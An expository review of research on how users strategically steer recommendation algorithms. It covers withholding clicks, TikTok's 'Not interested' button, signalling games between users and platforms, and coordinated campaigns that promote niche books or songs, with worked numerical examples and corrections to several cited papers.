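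The videos without the label need not be random picks from the whole catalogue. TikTok may have chosen them because they were popular, or personalised them in a way that hashtags don't reveal. If they were all random, exploration would be at least 50%, and withholding would leave the film user worse off. A more useful measure for the user is how much of the unwanted genre keeps appearing after they stop clicking on it. In the original film example, withholding leaves the user better off, ignoring the effort involved, as long as comedies make up less than one film in eight.

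Assuming 5% exploration and the models that allow for slips, a user who likes 80% of horrors gains from withholding clicks if they like between about 27% and 76% of comedies. If they like fewer comedies, the platform already gives them a horror feed. If they like more, the comedies they would miss are worth more to them than the extra horrors.

The effort condition looks easy to meet only because λ applies to the few films on which the user acts against their inclination. A real user also has to remember the plan and check each film's genre before clicking. If that attention reduces their utility by more than 0.08 per film, the user who likes 60 comedies is better off clicking honestly.

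## How far ahead a user must look for steering to pay

The film viewer who ignores comedies has to miss some good ones before the feed improves. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry count only long-run payoffs, so in their model any lasting improvement, however small, justifies any temporary loss. For a user who discounts later payoffs, the size of the temporary loss and how long the platform takes to respond also matter.

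### Cost, delay and discounting

Suppose steering costs the user c per round for n rounds, then raises their payoff by g in every later round. At a discount factor of γ, the costs add up to c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) and the gains to gγⁿ/(1 − γ). Steering pays only if

γⁿ > c/(c + g).

With c = 0.2, g = 0.1 and n = 5, γ must exceed about 0.92. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many future rounds a user takes into account, so the user must look about 13 rounds ahead.

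In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) interpret discounting as either a user's uncertainty about taking part in later rounds or present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate outcomes. If discounting reflects uncertainty, a user at the threshold has roughly an 8% chance of leaving after each round and stays for about 13 rounds on average.

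The horizon a user needs to benefit from steering grows quickly as the platform takes longer to respond. If the platform took 50 rounds instead of five, the user would need a horizon of about 124 rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a learner can exploit this by waiting before it acts on what it observes. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner waits 50 rounds, a user with a discount factor of 0.9 will give up at most about 0.05 of payoff in any round to mislead it.

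The film viewer who likes 80 horrors and 60 comedies needs a discount factor of about 0.95, or a horizon of 21 films, to benefit from steering. This assumes that there is 5% exploration, that steering takes no effort, and that the platform starts out undecided between the horror-only and everything models. People presumably discount by time more than by number of items, so the same person may look far enough ahead to steer TikTok, where 21 videos take minutes, but not Netflix.

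### Inconsistent preferences

The film viewer can ignore a comedy once they have decided to. Kleinberg and colleagues model people with less self-control, like their party guest with the potato chips. Their model has an impulsive self, "system 1", and a reflective self, "system 2", whose preferences they treat as the user's real ones.

System 2 decides whether to open the app. After that, each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, and if it does, the user goes straight on to the next item. Only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1 can system 2 choose to leave. System 2 also loses interest over time, wanting to continue after each item with probability q. Until then, an item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. The average session lasts

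1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items,

and its value to system 2 is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The second term in each expression covers the items that the user watches after system 2 is satisfied. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, a user without a system 1 watches five items and gains 5. At p = 0.8, the user watches nine items and gains only 1. Once p passes about 0.83, a visit has negative value and the user quits "cold turkey". As p rose, the platform would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Raising q to 0.89 with p at zero would also produce nine-item sessions, but they would be worth 9 to the user.

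*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models the conflict within a single choice. Users choose between items on the platform and something off it, using a weighted mix of how much each option enriches them and how much it tempts them. In both models, engagement is a poor guide to what people want. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 can do little about this except stay away, because what the platform shows doesn't depend on how the user behaves during the session.

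### Refusing a tempting recommendation

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, by Ali Shirali, models a user whose system 2 can steer. In one example, someone opens a music app at work wanting calm music, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. System 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, which starts a run of similar songs on autoplay. System 1 decides how long the run lasts, and the platform earns more from longer runs.

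Let a be the singer's music and b be calm music. The user gets rewards of r(a) and r(b) for accepting them, and the runs last 1/α(a) and 1/α(b) songs on average. The singer's runs are longer for all users. Working listeners get a higher reward from calm music, while relaxing listeners get a higher reward from the singer's music. A user's type is fixed within a session, but the same person can be a working listener in the morning and a relaxing listener in the evening.

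Users move first in this game. Each type of user commits to probabilities f(a) and f(b) of accepting the two kinds of music. The platform knows these probabilities and how common each type is, but not which type has just opened the app. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule after every acceptance or refusal, and recommends whatever maximises its own discounted listening time.

Occasional refusals have no effect. If the singer's runs last ten songs and calm runs last five, the singer remains more profitable unless a working listener accepts her less than half the time. In general, f(a) must be below α(a)/α(b).

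Shirali proves that the platform's best response is a linear rule. It recommends the singer if the sum of w·h over all types is at least zero, where w is the probability it currently gives to a type and

h = (1 − δ) ÷ [(1 − δf(a))(1 − δf(b))] × [f(a)/α(a) − f(b)/α(b)].

δ is the platform's own discount factor. The last bracket is the difference in listening time between recommending the singer once and recommending calm music once. The rest of the formula reflects what the platform can learn. When a working listener refuses the singer, the platform learns who is listening and switches to calm music, so trying the singer wastes only one round. If it starts with calm music and relaxing listeners accept that too, it never identifies them and loses five songs in every round.

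With δ = 0.9, h is 50 for relaxing listeners who accept everything and −5 for working listeners who always refuse the singer. The platform therefore starts with the singer unless more than 91% of the audience are working listeners. If it cared only about the current round, the threshold would be 50%.

### When the threat is enough

Shirali defines a type's steerable set as the strategies that make the platform start with that type's preferred music. Other users affect this set through the margin m, the sum of w·h over all other types. Working listeners have a non-empty steerable set only if their share of the audience times the length of a calm run, w/α(b), is at least m. The set then includes every acceptance rate for the singer from zero up to some maximum.

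Suppose working listeners make up 95% of the audience. The relaxing listeners contribute a margin of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, and working listeners can steer the platform with any acceptance rate up to 31%. They lose nothing by refusing the singer, because the platform predicts the refusal and never recommends her.

What other users refuse matters, as well as how many there are. If relaxing listeners held out for the singer and refused calm music, working listeners would need to make up only two-thirds of the audience instead of 91%. Starting with calm music would then also reveal whether a listener was working or relaxing, so the platform would lose less by trying it.

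### The threshold for everyone else

When the steerable set is empty, the platform starts with the singer and a working listener has to actually refuse. That brings nothing in the first round and r(b) in every later one, while accepting brings r(a) every time. Refusing is better if γ exceeds r(a)/r(b), which means an effective horizon of more than

r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)).

With rewards of 1 for calm music and 0.8 for the singer, the general condition has c = 0.8, g = 0.2 and n = 1, which gives a threshold of 5. For a listener who doesn't discount, the threshold is a session length, and refusing gives a higher total reward only in sessions longer than five recommendations. In a session of exactly five, accepting the singer every time gives a total of 4, and so does refusing once and then accepting calm music four times.

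Partial refusal is never the best choice, because accepting the singer some of the time only postpones the switch. The one exception is exactly at the threshold, where every acceptance rate is equally good. Listeners below the threshold accept her every time and get 0.2 less per round than they could have. Over 100 rounds they get 80, while a listener who refused once gets 99.

The threshold is highest when the user loses least by not steering. If the singer is worth 0.5 per round, the listener needs a horizon of only 2 rounds. If she is worth 0.95, the listener needs a horizon of 20, but accepting her for 100 rounds still brings 95 out of a possible 99. A high threshold therefore doesn't by itself indicate serious harm.

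Users may put off steering even if they look more than five recommendations ahead, which is probably easy on a short-video app. Shirali's constant discount factor leaves out this procrastination. Suppose a listener counts every round after the current one at half its value, with no further discounting. In a session of more than nine rounds, they would rather refuse the singer now than never, but they would prefer to wait and refuse her next time. Accepting her now is worth 0.8, while the round of calm music they lose by waiting counts for only 0.5. They face the same choice in the next round, so they may never refuse at all. To avoid this, they would have to count later rounds at more than 0.8 of their value, however long the session.

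### Adding a "not interested" button

Shirali then adds a small button that users can press to show disinterest, at a cost of c per press. They can press it and still accept the recommendation. If the steerable set is empty, a sufficiently far-sighted working listener presses whenever the singer comes up, and accepts her just under α(a)/α(b) of the time. The threshold becomes

[r(b) − (r(a) · α(a)/α(b) − c)] ÷ (r(b) − r(a)).

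With a ratio of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, it falls from 5 to 3.5.

The button helps because it identifies a working listener without requiring them to forgo the full 0.8 from the music. After pressing it, the listener can still accept the singer about half the time. That is worth 0.4, less 0.1 for the press, so the sacrifice falls from 0.8 to 0.5, while the later gain is still 0.2 a round. Procrastination also becomes less likely, because the listener now needs to count later rounds at only about 0.71 of their value for steering to be worthwhile.

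Even after pressing the button, the listener must refuse the singer often enough that calm music produces more listening time than she does. The platform maximises listening time, so it has no reason to play calm music to somebody who presses the button but keeps accepting the singer. The more tempting she is, the more often the listener must refuse her, and the less the button helps.

The table shows the thresholds for rewards of 1 and 0.8. Without a button, the threshold is 5 in every row.

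| Length of the singer's runs, compared with calm runs | α(a)/α(b) | Threshold with a free button | Threshold with a button costing 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 times | 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 times | 0.1 | 4.6 | 5.0 (not worth pressing) |

In many economic models, a signal is believable only if sending it requires some sacrifice, because the sacrifice deters bluffing. Nobody has a reason to bluff here, since a listener who is relaxing would press the button and get calm music they don't want. Working listeners are therefore best off if pressing the button requires no sacrifice.

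Shirali also writes that pressing can enlarge the steerable set, but the formula for the set implies that pressing shrinks it when other users favour the singer. With 95% working listeners, the highest acceptance rate that still steers the platform would fall from 31% to 24% if the listener pressed every time. The press identifies the listener immediately, so the platform loses less by trying the singer first. The button helps the listener by shortening how far ahead they must look for steering to be worthwhile.

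TikTok has a button of this kind, labelled "Not interested". Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested it with automated accounts on the mobile app. They copied one account's viewing history to several others, then had the accounts behave differently. In an initial test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account with no history.

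The accounts that pressed the button had watched each cooking video first. In Shirali's model, a platform would ignore a press from a user who kept watching everything. TikTok evidently gives the press some weight even when the user keeps watching, so the button is more useful than the model implies.

Pressing the button beat skipping less consistently in the 15 runs that followed, which also covered fitness and sports betting. It worked significantly better in ten of them and about as well in the other five. Users also have to find the button, which is in the share menu or behind a long press.

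### Does the platform know what a refusal means?

A single refusal is enough in Shirali's model because the platform knows every type's strategy. If relaxing listeners never refuse the singer, anyone who refuses must be working. Shirali lists the assumption that the platform knows this as a simplification, but considers it reasonable because platforms have so much data on how people behave.

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, give some support for treating users as leaders. They show that the side that adapts more slowly ends up leading. If an email provider retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers do best to plan for the filter their emails will produce, not the current one. A music platform that retrains daily could similarly keep up with listeners whose habits change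 over months.

But the leader in that argument is a whole population. A platform can learn from past sessions how working listeners usually behave, but not that one of them has just decided to refuse the singer. If all the others accept her, a refusal has zero probability under every type's strategy, so the platform can't use Bayes' rule to update on it. Shirali avoids this problem by assuming that a whole type changes its strategy together and that the platform knows about the change from the start.

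Real refusals are also ambiguous, because a relaxing listener may skip a song they have heard too often. Suppose a platform does not model user types and only tracks how often this user accepts the singer. It starts with a record of eight acceptances in ten recommendations and switches to calm music when the rate drops below half. The user must then refuse seven times in a row to trigger the switch, which raises the threshold from 5 to 32.

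The next table applies the general condition to different response times. The sacrifice per round is 0.8 without the button and 0.5 with it, and the later gain is 0.2.

| Rounds before the platform switches | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 9.4 |
| 7 | 32 | 21 |
| 20 | 90 | 60 |

TikTok needed more than one signal in the cooking test. Across 200 videos, the accounts that skipped still received about 32 cooking videos each, while those that pressed the button received nine or ten.

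Steering can therefore work on a platform that doesn't know users' strategies, but it takes longer. The platform that tracks acceptance rates treats every refusal as sincere dislike and still ends up playing calm music. However, users can't influence such a platform just by being prepared to refuse. Even if 95% of its audience would refuse the singer, it will keep recommending her until somebody does.

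Shirali's thresholds also depend on the improvement lasting for the rest of the session. In the final phase of the TikTok test, Kaplan and colleagues switched some accounts back to watching the topic they had been avoiding, and compared them with accounts that kept avoiding it, in five runs per topic. After a period of skipping, the topic came back in all five cooking runs, four fitness runs and two betting runs. After a period of pressing the button, it came back in two cooking runs, two fitness runs and one betting run.

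Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026) reports that unwanted topics may reappear within minutes after a user stops pressing "Not Interested". The accounts in the test had also started watching those topics again, which TikTok could reasonably treat as renewed interest, so the results don't show what happens to a user who stops pressing the button but keeps skipping the videos. They are more relevant to a user with a strong system 1, who is likely to watch the next tempting video that appears.

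If the improvement wears off, even a very patient user may not make up the loss from steering. In the example with c = 0.2, g = 0.1 and n = 5, without discounting, the user loses 1 in total while steering, so the better feed has to last more than ten rounds. At a discount factor of 0.95, it has to last more than 17.

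## When many users strategize: exaggerated differences and coordinated campaigns

The film and music platforms in the earlier examples used fixed assumptions about how each kind of user behaves. A real platform estimates this from the behaviour of all its users. If many people steer, its estimate of typical behaviour changes, and so does its interpretation of everyone else's clicks.

### A signalling game with many users

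Haupt and colleagues model this as a signalling game, in which users know their own tastes and the platform has to infer them. The game runs in three steps:

1. The platform commits to a policy, which is a rule that turns the record of what a user consumed into the type of content they will get later.
2. During the cold start, the platform shows the user items of every type. The user follows a plan, which gives the probability of consuming an item of each type.
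3. The platform applies its policy to the record and shows the user the chosen type of content from then on.

θ(j) is the probability that a user likes an item of type j, a(j) is the probability that they consume it, and p(j) is that type's share of the cold start. The number of type-j items in the user's record follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, with mean p(j) · a(j). These means sum to at most 1, so the cold start records at most one item per user on average, and many users leave no record at all.

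Payoffs for single items are the same as in the film example: 1 for a liked item, −1 for a disliked one and 0 for skipping. The expected payoff from the cold start is the sum over types of

p(j) · [2 · min(θ(j), a(j)) − a(j)],

which is highest when a(j) = θ(j), meaning that the user consumes exactly what they like. The later payoff is W · θ(x), where x is the type the platform chose. W is the future weight, γ/(1 − γ) for a discount factor of γ, and can be read as the number of later items that count after discounting.

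Haupt and colleagues compare two kinds of platform, both with the same payoff as the user. One knows how tastes are distributed in the population and chooses its policy by anticipating how users will respond, which gives a Stackelberg equilibrium. The other is naive and assumes that consumption reflects users' true tastes. If a group of users never consumes mainstream items, the naive platform concludes that they don't like any.

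In a naive-platform equilibrium, the platform's policy is best for the tastes users appear to have, and each user's plan is a best response to that policy. Each user is too small a part of the population to change the policy alone.

### Why users distort when everybody wants the same thing

A sparse record leads to mistakes even if every user is honest. A user who has consumed one widely liked item looks much like any other user. Users know their own tastes, so they can make mistakes less likely by avoiding items that would make those tastes harder to infer.

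Haupt and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that a naive platform would serve at least two types of content, that no user is indifferent between them, and that every θ(j) lies strictly between 0 and 1. Honest consumption is then not an equilibrium once users care enough about the future. In the proof, some user loses at most θ(j) by giving up a misleading type of content. Doing so raises the chance of getting their favourite type by a fixed amount, worth C per later item, so the user gains overall when W exceeds θ(j)/C. The theorem guarantees only that somebody will distort their consumption, and some groups may have no reason to.

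### Why a minority skips mainstream items

The paper's main example has majority and minority users, and equal shares of majority, mainstream and minority content. In a numerical version, majority users like all majority items, 90% of mainstream items and no minority items. Minority users like no majority items, 90% of mainstream items and 90% of minority items. The future weight is 2.

The platform shows minority items to anyone who has consumed a minority item or who has consumed neither majority nor mainstream items, so it treats users who have consumed nothing as minority users. It shows everyone else majority items.

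An honest minority user gets 0.3 from mainstream items and 0.3 from minority items in the cold start. There is a 19% chance, (1 − e^−0.3) · e^−0.3, that the user's record contains a mainstream item but no minority item. In that case, the platform shows the user majority items, which they never like. The user's total payoff is 0.6 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.81 = 2.05.

A user who skips every mainstream item loses 0.3 but is certain to get minority items later, for a total of 0.3 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.10. Skipping is worthwhile only if the future weight exceeds about 1.74. Skipping only some mainstream items is never the best plan, because each further cut in consumption lowers the risk by more than the one before.

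Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users will consume every minority item, including the 10% they dislike. This doesn't follow from the stated policy. A user who skips mainstream items is already certain of getting minority items, so consuming the disliked ones only lowers the payoff, from 2.10 to 2.07. The paper's calculation uses a stricter rule, which gives the user minority items only after they consume a minority item and no mainstream item. Under that rule, a user with a blank record gets majority items, and overconsumption raises the payoff from 0.77 to 0.78. Whether users exaggerate their interest or merely hide part of it thus depends on how the platform treats a blank record.

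Majority users hardly distort. Consuming the mainstream items they dislike would make a blank record less likely, but with these numbers they would gain only about 0.0015.

### How large the minority is, and how long the cold start lasts

The minority's size matters because the platform must have a reason to treat a blank record as evidence that a user belongs to the minority. The paper gives the minority's share as 1/(1 + e^(−(1−ε)/3)), where ε is the share of mainstream items that users dislike, set at 10%. That comes to 57%, a majority, because the formula has a sign error. Applying Bayes' rule as the paper does gives 1/(1 + e^((1−ε)/3)), or 43%.

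Without the overconsumption, the required share is slightly higher. Minority users then consume only 90% of minority items, so the naive platform estimates that a wrong guess harms them slightly less than it harms majority users. It treats a blank record as a sign of a minority user only if minority users make up at least 44% of the population. In a smaller minority, users would have no reason to skip mainstream items, because the platform would still recommend majority items to users with blank records.

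A longer cold start changes both conditions. The table assumes the same tastes and the same policy.

| Average number of items in the cold start | Smallest minority share that supports skipping | Future weight above which skipping pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 17% | 9.6 |
| 10 | 4% | 70 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 2,700 |

As the cold start includes more items, a majority user becomes very unlikely to leave a blank record, so a blank record can suggest that a user belongs to even a tiny minority. But an honest minority user also becomes very likely to consume at least one minority item, which reveals their group. Skipping mainstream items therefore means giving up more and prevents fewer mistakes. After a cold start of 20 items, a user would have to care about 2,700 later items for skipping to be worthwhile, which is conceivable on TikTok but hardly on Netflix.

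Minority users are easy to identify in this example because majority users never consume minority items. If tastes overlapped more, consuming one minority item would be weaker evidence that a user belongs to the minority, and users would have reason to avoid misleading items for longer.

### Who loses from the distortion

A naive platform can't tell from the minority's behaviour that these users also like mainstream items. So when it is unsure about a user, it doesn't make the safest choice of showing something both groups enjoy. The next table compares payoffs per user under the original one-item cold start.

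| Policy and behaviour | Minority user | Majority user |
|---|---|---|
| Stated policy, minority user honest | 2.05 | 1.57 |
| Stated policy, minority user skips mainstream items | 2.10 | 1.57 |
| Mainstream items for everybody, all users honest | 2.40 | 2.43 |
| Majority items after a majority item, otherwise mainstream items, all users honest | 2.40 | 2.49 |

Haupt and colleagues use the third policy to show that strategic behaviour can reduce welfare. Without personalisation, nobody has a reason to distort their behaviour, and everybody gets items they like 90% of the time. Majority users lose most from the stated policy in this example. Each has a 53% chance of leaving a blank record, in which case they get minority items, none of which they like.

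A platform that anticipates strategic behaviour does at least as well for users overall as a naive one. It shares the users' interests and could always choose the naive platform's policy, so it departs from that policy only to make them better off in total. But it needs to know users' real tastes, and it has to learn them mostly from distorted behaviour.

The platform can also arrive at the fourth policy without anticipating users' strategies. If minority users are honest, a naive platform learns that they like mainstream items and shows those whenever it is unsure. Minority users like mainstream items as much as minority items, so they gain nothing by distorting their behavior. Honesty is then also an equilibrium if the minority makes up more than about 10% of the population. The theorem about distortion doesn't rule this out, because it requires every θ(j) to lie strictly between 0 and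 1, and here some are exactly 0 or 1.

The same population can therefore settle into either pattern, much as a misspecified platform can settle on either of two beliefs about one user. Minority users would each gain 0.3 if they switched together from skipping to honesty, but one who switched alone would lose 0.05, because the platform would still take a mainstream item as proof that the user belongs to the majority.

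Distortion harms other users of the same type by changing what the platform treats as typical of them. When most minority users avoid mainstream items, a member who behaves naturally no longer fits the group. Haupt and colleagues state a general result for populations with two types of user: if one type distorts in equilibrium, each of its members would be at least as well off if the other members stopped.

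That result is too strong. The proof assumes that honesty among the rest of a group can only make it easier for the platform to recognise the group's members, but sometimes the platform recognises them because they distort their behaviour. Suppose that both groups like only 40% of mainstream items and that the minority is 45% of the population. Majority users then do best by consuming every mainstream item they see, and minority users by skipping them all. The platform can infer that a user with a blank record belongs to the minority, and each minority user gets 2.10. If minority users became honest while majority users kept consuming everything, the platform would recommend mainstream items to users with blank records, and a minority user would get only about 1.49.

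So a group can gain or lose from its members' exaggerations. It tends to lose when they avoid items that they like a lot and that the platform could otherwise have used as a safe choice.

### Raising other people's favourites

Some users try to change what strangers see. On BookTok, TikTok's community of readers, people have deliberately engaged with books by marginalised authors because they thought the algorithm was suppressing those books. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *User Altruism in Recommendation Systems*, model such campaigns, and their survey suggests that attempts to influence other people's feeds are fairly common.

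Their platform uses collaborative filtering. It keeps a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item, and each rating stands for every kind of engagement, from likes to viewing time. No platform can observe every rating, so it fills the gaps by assuming that the table is low-rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns explain most of it.

This assumption hurts small groups with unusual tastes. Fedorova and colleagues give the example of ten users and ten items, where two of the users each like one item that nobody else likes. If the platform is missing only those two of the 100 ratings, the simplest way to complete the table is to fill both columns with zeros. Two of the ten users then get poor recommendations because 2% of the data is missing. Other completions would fit the known ratings equally well, but this one has the fewest non-zero entries.

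To make the game tractable, the model replaces this gradual learning with a single step. The platform applies a singular value decomposition, which splits the table into separate patterns and gives each a strength, known as its singular value. It keeps only the patterns whose strength exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff represents the limit on how much exploration and computing the platform can do. The platform then gives each user the item with their highest estimated rating, choosing the most popular if several tie.

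If the two groups like entirely different items, and every majority pattern is stronger than every minority one, a cutoff between the two sets of patterns preserves the majority's tastes perfectly and erases the minority's. The platform then shows majority users their favourites, but its estimated ratings for minority users are all zero, so it shows them a popular item they don't like.

### A case with thirteen users

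Suppose nine majority users rate item A at 1 and four minority users rate item B at 1, with all other ratings zero. A pattern in which m users give one item a rating of 1 has a singular value of √m, so the majority's is 3 and the minority's is 2. If the platform discards patterns with singular values below 2.1, it drops the minority's pattern and shows everybody A. The total payoff, the sum of each user's true rating of the item they get, is then 9 out of a possible 13.

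Now let two majority users rate B at 0.9, although they have no interest in it. To find the new singular values, take the sum of squared ratings for each item, 9 for A and 4 + 2 × 0.81 = 5.62 for B, and the sum of the products of each user's two ratings, 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the 2 × 2 table with 9 and 5.62 on the diagonal and 1.8 elsewhere:

7.31 ± √(1.69² + 1.8²) = 9.78 and 4.84.

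The singular values are therefore 3.13 and 2.20. Both exceed the cutoff, so the platform keeps the whole table and shows the minority B. The two helpers still get A, because they rated it higher. The total payoff rises to 13 and nobody is worse off.

One helper would have been enough, since a single rating of 0.9 lifts the second singular value to 2.15. But more help is not always better:

| Majority users who rate B at 0.9 | Second singular value | What the platform shows | Total payoff |
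|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | A to everybody | 9 |
| 1 | 2.15 | A to the majority, B to the minority | 13 |
| 2 | 2.20 | A to the majority, B to the minority | 13 |
| 4 | 2.101 | A to the majority, B to the minority | 13 |
| 5 | 2.00 | A to everybody | 9 |
| 7 | 1.74 | B to everybody | 4 |
| 9 | 1.40 | B to everybody | 4 |

Each extra rating makes B more prominent, but it also makes liking B look like part of liking A. Once most of A's fans also rate B highly, one pattern describes nearly the whole table, so the platform discards what distinguished the two groups and recommends the same item to everybody. With seven or more helpers, that item is B, which the nine majority users don't want.

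The minority could sometimes help itself. If its four members raised their ratings of B from 1 to 1.06, the singular value would reach 2.12 and the platform would keep their pattern. This is a small version of the exaggeration that Haupt and colleagues describe. It works only if the scale allows ratings above the honest one. Most of A's fans have room to raise their ratings of B because they start from zero.

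### When a campaign is sure to work

Fedorova and colleagues give conditions under which such a campaign is guaranteed to succeed. It concerns an item whose fans like nothing else. N majority users raise their rating of it from 0 to η, which must be lower than every majority user's rating of their own favourite. The campaign succeeds if the cutoff is above the minority's strongest singular value and its square is below

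min(σ², η²N + S) − η · √n · V.

σ is the majority's smallest non-zero singular value, S is the sum of the squared genuine ratings for the promoted item, and n is the number of majority items. V is the largest total rating that the helpers give to any one majority item. The last term is a penalty for overlap, and it is smallest when the helpers' own favourites differ.

With a single majority item, a campaign can never meet this condition, because the penalty always exceeds what the helpers add. The case with thirteen users works anyway, so the condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose instead that there are four majority items, N helpers are split evenly among them, and favourites are rated 1. At η = 0.9, the penalty is 0.45N and the new ratings add 0.81N. Recruiting from several fandoms is therefore safer than recruiting from one.

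The paper also provides an algorithm that looks for a suitable η, and shows that small errors in the algorithm's inputs do no harm. Those inputs include the platform's cutoff and the majority's singular values, which few users could estimate. In the model, the act of helping also doesn't reduce a user's payoff, which depends only on the item they are shown. But on a platform that relies on viewing time, helpers would have to sit through videos they don't enjoy.

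Complete separation of tastes is another strong assumption. An appendix relaxes it by letting minority users also like some popular items, but this version requires a very large gap in popularity. With 100 items, the square of the weakest popular pattern's singular value must be more than about 5,700 times the total rating of the best-liked niche item. The appendix proves that campaigns can help under these conditions but gives no algorithm for designing one.

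### The Goodreads simulation

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea under looser conditions using data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They trained four copies of a small language model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, to recommend young-adult books. Each copy received up to 25 of a user's interactions from before 2015 and four books from 2015, and had to pick out the two books that the user had added to their shelf.

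One copy was trained on the real records of 85,238 users. On 21,310 other users, it found both books 66.9% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It found at least one 98.8% of the time, which is less impressive than it looks because guessing would do so 83% of the time.

This copy did badly with niche books. The researchers picked ten little-known authors and found people who had shelved those authors' 2015 books, then tested whether the copy would recommend the niche book to them over a popular one. It did so in 47 of 149 cases, or 32%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

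The other three copies learned from records that the researchers had altered to imitate a campaign. They enlisted a random 80% of the users who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books. In each enlisted user's record, they replaced the less popular of the two correct answers with one of the ten niche books. They also added earlier books by one, three or seven of the ten authors to the user's history, each rated four out of five.

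When each user added one book, the model recommended the niche book in 145 of the 149 cases, or 97%. Matthew Crow's book was recommended to all 15 of its readers, up from one. When each user added seven books, the model recommended the niche book in 142 cases, so adding more of the authors' older work did not help further.

The share of ordinary test users for whom the model found both books fell from 66.9% to between 64.0% and 65.1%, which suggests a modest loss of accuracy. Fedorova and colleagues describe the loss as minimal because the share for whom it found at least one book fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

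The test can't detect the main risk of a campaign, which is that the model will recommend the niche book too widely. Everyone in the 149 cases had shelved the book, so a model that recommended it to every user would have scored 100%. The ordinary test would rarely detect this either, because its wrong answers were random books from 2015 and seldom included one of the ten niche books. The case with thirteen users suggests that a campaign could overshoot when four-fifths of an audience takes part. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller campaigns to work as well but did not train models to check.

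### Why the platform may welcome the protest

In the model, the platform gains from these campaigns, though people often see them as resistance to it. If the platform cares about accurate recommendations, its payoff is the users' total payoff, which rises from 9 to 13 in the case with two helpers.

For a platform that cares about engagement, Fedorova and colleagues measure payoff by the sum of all ratings, reasoning that the platform can sell advertising against any activity. Two added ratings of 0.9 raise that sum from 13 to 14.8, whether or not the campaign helps anybody. With seven helpers, engagement would rise to 19.3 while the users' total payoff would fall to 4. An engagement-driven platform therefore has no reason to discourage a campaign that has gone too far, at least until users tire of the results.

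Data Skeptic's *Collective Altruism in Recommender Systems*, a podcast interview with Fedorova, attributes the platform's gain to clearer signals about what users prefer. This explanation fits a successful campaign, after which the platform can detect the minority's tastes, but it doesn't fit the engagement measure, which counts the helpers' feigned interest the same as real interest.

### Promoting a song through playlists

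A campaign can succeed with less than four-fifths of an audience if its members know where to act. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song to other listeners. Each fan adds the song to one playlist and changes nothing else, so the fans only have to coordinate where in the playlist it goes.

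The service learns from millions of playlists which songs tend to follow others, and uses this to recommend the next songs for a playlist. For each sequence of songs, it shows only the few highest-ranked candidates. A song ranked just below them is not shown, so a small effort spread evenly can achieve nothing.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested two ways around this. In the first, fans place the new song directly after the rarest song in their playlist. Because so few playlists contain that rare song, one placement may be enough to make the new song the one that most often follows it. In the second, fans place the new song just before a very popular song, so that many of them target similar sequences.

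They tested both on a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had used for all its listeners. They trained this version on 980,000 Spotify playlists. Their measure, amplification, is the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of training playlists that the fans altered. A value of 1 means that the two shares are equal.

| Share of playlists the fans control | After the rarest song | Random position | Fixed position near the start |
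|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 22.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 16.4 | 3.4 | at most 0.02 |
| 0.2% | 10.7 | 4.3 | at most 0.07 |

When the fans controlled 0.02% of playlists, an amplification of 22.8 meant that the model recommended the song for about one playlist in 220. That is a small share of playlists, but a lot for an unknown artist. At its best, the method brought the song about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data. Placing the song before popular songs began to work once the fans controlled about 0.1% of playlists, and reached an amplification of 10 at about 2%.

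To find the rarest song in a playlist, fans must know how often songs appear across the whole service. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner substituted the public play counts that Spotify displayed in 2024, even though the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A group with 1% of playlists still achieved over 85% of the amplification possible with full information, and one with 0.1% achieved about half. Play counts are far easier to obtain than the singular values used in the Goodreads paper's algorithm.

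The campaign did little harm to other listeners' recommendations. Even when fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations displaced a song that would have suited the listener. The displaced songs came from artists at every level of popularity, and the recommendations fans received were as accurate as before. Unlike the Goodreads test, this one would have detected a model that recommended the song to everybody in place of better choices.

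The same method would work for people with less sympathetic aims. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that famous artists could use it to become more famous, and that one person with many playlists could look like many people acting together. Data Skeptic also mentions that platforms have difficulty distinguishing coordinated people from bots. A fan campaign in which each member makes one small, plausible change is particularly hard to tell from ordinary use.

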